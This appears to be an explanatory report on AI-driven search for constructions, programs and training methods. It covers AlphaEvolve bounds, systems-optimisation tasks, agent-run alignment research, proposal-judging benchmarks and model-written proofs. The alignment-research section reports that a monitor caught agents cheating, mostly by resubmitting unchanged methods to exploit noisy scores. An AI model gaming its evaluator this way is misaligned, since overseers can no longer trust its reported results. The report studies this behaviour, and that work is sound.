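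They also suggest putting failure to more practical use by running AlphaEvolve on large classes of problems and labeling the ones it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". Such a label would need a date and the name of the model, because AlphaEvolve's results improve with the underlying model. A single sentence in the prompt also changed the outcome for Nikodym sets.

### Why a construction proves only one side

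A packing of 26 circles whose radii sum to 2.6359 proves that this sum is attainable but, like the 48-multiplication scheme, does not rule out a better result. A failed search for 2.65 does not rule it out either, since the search may have stopped too early. For example, on the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better and nothing can exceed 1, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962. The mathematicians Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it began using such methods too and reached 0.961.

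The best known construction can fall far short of the best proved upper limit. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve's arrangement has 593 spheres touching the central one, while the limit is 868. In five dimensions, the best known arrangement has 40 and the limit is 44.

Some limits also come from an object that a program can check. The limit of 240 spheres in eight dimensions is an elegant example. Mark the N points where the outer spheres touch the central one, and let t be the cosine of the angle between two of these points, seen from the centre. Two spheres do not overlap if t ≤ 1/2. Now take the polynomial

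f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)² t² (t − 1/2),

which is never positive for t between −1 and 1/2. Add up f over all N² ordered pairs of points, including each point paired with itself. Every pair of different points contributes zero or less. A point paired with itself has t = 1 and contributes f(1) = 2.25. The total is therefore at most 2.25N.

A theorem that covers this polynomial gives a bound in the other direction, because the total must be at least N² times the average of f over the whole sphere. That average is 3/320, so

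(3/320)N² ≤ 2.25N, which gives N ≤ 240.

In eight dimensions, a polynomial can be used to prove that at most 240 equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. An arrangement with 240 exists, so 240 is the exact maximum. A search could look for such polynomials and score each by the limit it proves. Georgiev and colleagues had no way to do this for strong limits on touching spheres, but they note that computation can supply both upper and lower bounds for the constant in the first autocorrelation inequality. That constant lies between 1.28 and 1.5032, and AlphaEvolve improved only the upper bound.

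For other problems, nobody knows of such an object. One of the 67 problems is to find how small a volume a collection of thin prisms pointing in different directions can occupy. AlphaEvolve could search for tight arrangements, but Georgiev and colleagues did not consider it feasible to reproduce the lower bound, a recent theorem by Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl.

### Every size, every input and every attacker

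A similar gap appears when a method must work for every size. In a flat version of the prism problem, the task is to slide n thin triangles sideways so that they cover as little area as possible. For a fixed n, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by Keich within one or two hours. The researchers then asked for readable programs that work for any n and scored them on a mixture of small and large values of n. These programs did worse than Keich's construction when n was large.

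The researchers next suggested Keich's construction to AlphaEvolve as a starting point. AlphaEvolve extended it from powers of 2 to all n, but the covered area jumped just after each power of 2 because the program placed the extra triangle far from the others. The researchers noticed this on a graph and prompted AlphaEvolve to fix it. An evaluator that used only powers of 2 would not have detected the jumps. Only a proof can cover every n, as one did for the Kakeya sets in three dimensions.

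Running time has the same problem. For one version of transaction scheduling, Cheng and colleagues required programs to run in time proportional to n, the number of transactions. Establishing this requires reasoning about the code, because timings can't rule out that a program becomes slow on inputs larger than those tested.

Such reasoning can also correct a published claim. In a version without the time limit, their best program takes each of the n transactions out of the schedule and tries it in all n positions. Its published running time is O(n²), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to n². That matches the number of schedules the program tries in one pass, but writing out each schedule takes n steps, so one pass takes at least about n³ steps, or 125 million for the 500 transactions in their tests.

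The program also repeats the pass until the makespan stops falling. Every operation in the simulator takes one unit of time, so each pass except the last must shorten the makespan by at least one unit. The number of passes is therefore at most the starting makespan plus one. This bound holds for every input, including those that a timing test would have left out.

Security is harder still, because a security claim must cover every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Suppose a program checks a 16-character access code character by character and stops at the first mismatch. It gives the right answer for every input, and stopping early saves time, so a search that rewards correctness and speed would favour it. But an attacker who can time the program precisely can work out the code one character at a time. If each character has 16 possible values, this takes at most 256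 guesses, compared with up to 16¹⁶ without the timing.

An evaluator can test for this attack now that people know about it, but a program that resists every known attack may still be insecure. The method is better suited to finding attacks, because one successful attack proves that a program is insecure.

### Which computer-systems problems fit

Cheng and colleagues find that the method works best when the necessary change affects a small, isolated part of a system, when it is easy to determine which of two programs is better and whether both are valid, and when evaluation is fast and cheap. Schedulers, load balancers and programs that manage a cache usually qualify. In the summer of 2025, several students tried the approach on 11 tasks, mainly with OpenEvolve. These are some of their results:

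| Task | Compared with the best earlier method | Time | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign AI models to GPUs | 18.5% cheaper | 40 minutes | $5 |
| Run jobs on cheap, interruptible machines | 7% higher savings on average | 5 hours | $20 |
| Repair network measurements | 9% better score | 8 hours | $10 |
| Copy data between clouds | Same cost | 1 hour | $5 |
| Compress a model's weights | Similar size, 14.2% worse on a measure of text prediction | 12 hours | $20 |

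The students used different settings, so the rows do not show which tasks are easiest. The times also leave out the hours or days that people spent writing prompts and evaluators. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students, who spent about 40% of their research time designing and evaluating solutions. Even if a search eliminated all of that work, the other 60% would remain, including choosing the problem and building the means to test it.

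Cloud companies rent out spare machines at 60 to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any time, and every restart wastes some time. In the task with these interruptible machines, a program has to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. The best earlier rule used any cheap machine whenever the job was behind schedule, even one that would soon disappear. The evolved program tracks how stable the cheap machines have been recently and waits if they look unreliable and there is time to spare.

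The evolved program met every deadline in the recorded data, but that does not show that it always will. If normal machines are always available, a program could guarantee this by switching to one while there is still just enough time for the restart and the remaining work, then staying there. The evolved program contains a rule much like this, so a proof may well be possible.

Other systems problems are a poor fit. Consensus protocols let many computers agree on the same data even when some of them fail. Changing how such a protocol sends messages may require matching changes in how it stores data and detects failures, and the language models of 2025 were less reliable with such changes. Coding agents that can work across many files may have reduced this limitation since then. Free rewriting of database queries is also a poor fit because queries, like programs, have no general test of equivalence.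 A search could be limited to provably safe rewrites, such as changing the order in which a query joins its tables. Cheng and colleagues also expect less benefit where existing solvers apply, which is consistent with how well solvers did on AlphaEvolve's geometry problems.

Cheng and colleagues regard validity as easy to verify in this field, for example by checking whether a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Such checks are easy once someone thinks of them, but later researchers found evaluators for transaction scheduling and table reordering that lacked them.

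Even a valid program needs a score that weighs its qualities against one another. For table reordering, the score was

0.5 × reuse + 0.5 / (1 + running time),

where reuse is the fraction of text that the language model does not have to process again. If the time is in seconds, cutting it from 1 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.083, as much as raising reuse by 17 percentage points. Few users would have chosen that exchange rate deliberately. Cheng and colleagues had trouble choosing the weights for another task and suggest that future systems could learn them by asking people to choose between pairs of solutions.

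### Replacing a vague goal with measurable ones

Many goals have no obvious formula, so researchers have to find measurable substitutes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe an attempt at Anthropic to do this for alignment failures, which are behaviours that a model's developers do not want, such as deceiving or flattering users. The team chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure and had AI agents search for training methods that would remove them from small open models.

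For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate evaluator then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each one, the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

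The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. A method therefore had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods helped with almost every failure. The gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so variety in the benchmarks appears to have helped.

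The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The comparison also favors the agents because their figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

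A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent deliberately exploited the selection effect by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One such attempt reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some cheating.

The experiment succeeded because researchers had already turned each failure into several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that agents have no benchmark to improve on when a failure is too new or too rare for one to exist.

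### Judging research without a reliable score

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals when the only available standard is expert judgement. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and most of the models tested were not clearly better than chance.

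The human judgments used as the standard are themselves unreliable. At first, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only cases where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% figure therefore applies to relatively clear cases. People may not be able to score a typical pair of proposals reliably either.

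Some of the models' errors were systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it averaged 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

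If a model judges proposals correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 judgements is right about 98% of the time. But asking the same model again mostly repeats a systematic error, and a search that used the model as its evaluator would increasingly produce proposals that the model overrates.

Newer models have not clearly improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The rerun used too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but it gave no sign that greater ability in mathematics or programming improved judgement on this test.

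Models also differ from researchers in the proposals they write. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* treats a match as agreement rather than quality, because a proposal that nobody pursued may still be good. In a blinded comparison, however, experts rated the models' unmatched proposals as less feasible than unmatched human papers. The human papers had an advantage because their authors had already carried out the work.

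The results are very different when the same broad skill has a measurable outcome. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) gives models and experts a fixed research problem and measures how much computing their experiments need to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Models therefore have some research judgement. They are good at choosing the next experiment when the results will show whether they were right, but much less reliable at judging which problem or plan deserves the effort.

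### When a model writes the proof itself

Several of the limits described above apply to this kind of search, not to AI in general. A language model can prove a theorem directly, without raising a score step by step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The largest collection of such results appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according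 to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

Direct proof removes the restriction to one side, because a proof can show that no better packing exists, that a construction works for every n, or that a program never exceeds a certain running time. It also reduces the need for partial progress, since a model that can write the whole proof does not need intermediate scores. A search that depends on small improvements would have nothing to build on if its evaluator used Lean to score proofs, because an argument with one missing step would fail just as nonsense would.

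Georgiev and colleagues' view about deep new insights therefore applies to AlphaEvolve as they used it in 2025. A model that reasons its way to a proof may be able to solve problems that such a search cannot. One system can also use both methods, with the search proposing a construction and the model proving that it is optimal or works in general.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, but more than half of the manuscripts came without Lean code, so people have to check those in other ways. When a manuscript does include code, people still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model reported no progress remain open, because failing to find a proof, like failing to find a packing, does not show that none exists.

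Security proofs usually depend on assumptions, such as that nobody can factor large numbers quickly, and a proof about a program may not cover what an attacker can learn from its timing. Proofs also cannot settle empirical questions. For example, the capacity that Google's scheduling rule saves depends on which jobs people submit, so somebody has to measure it.
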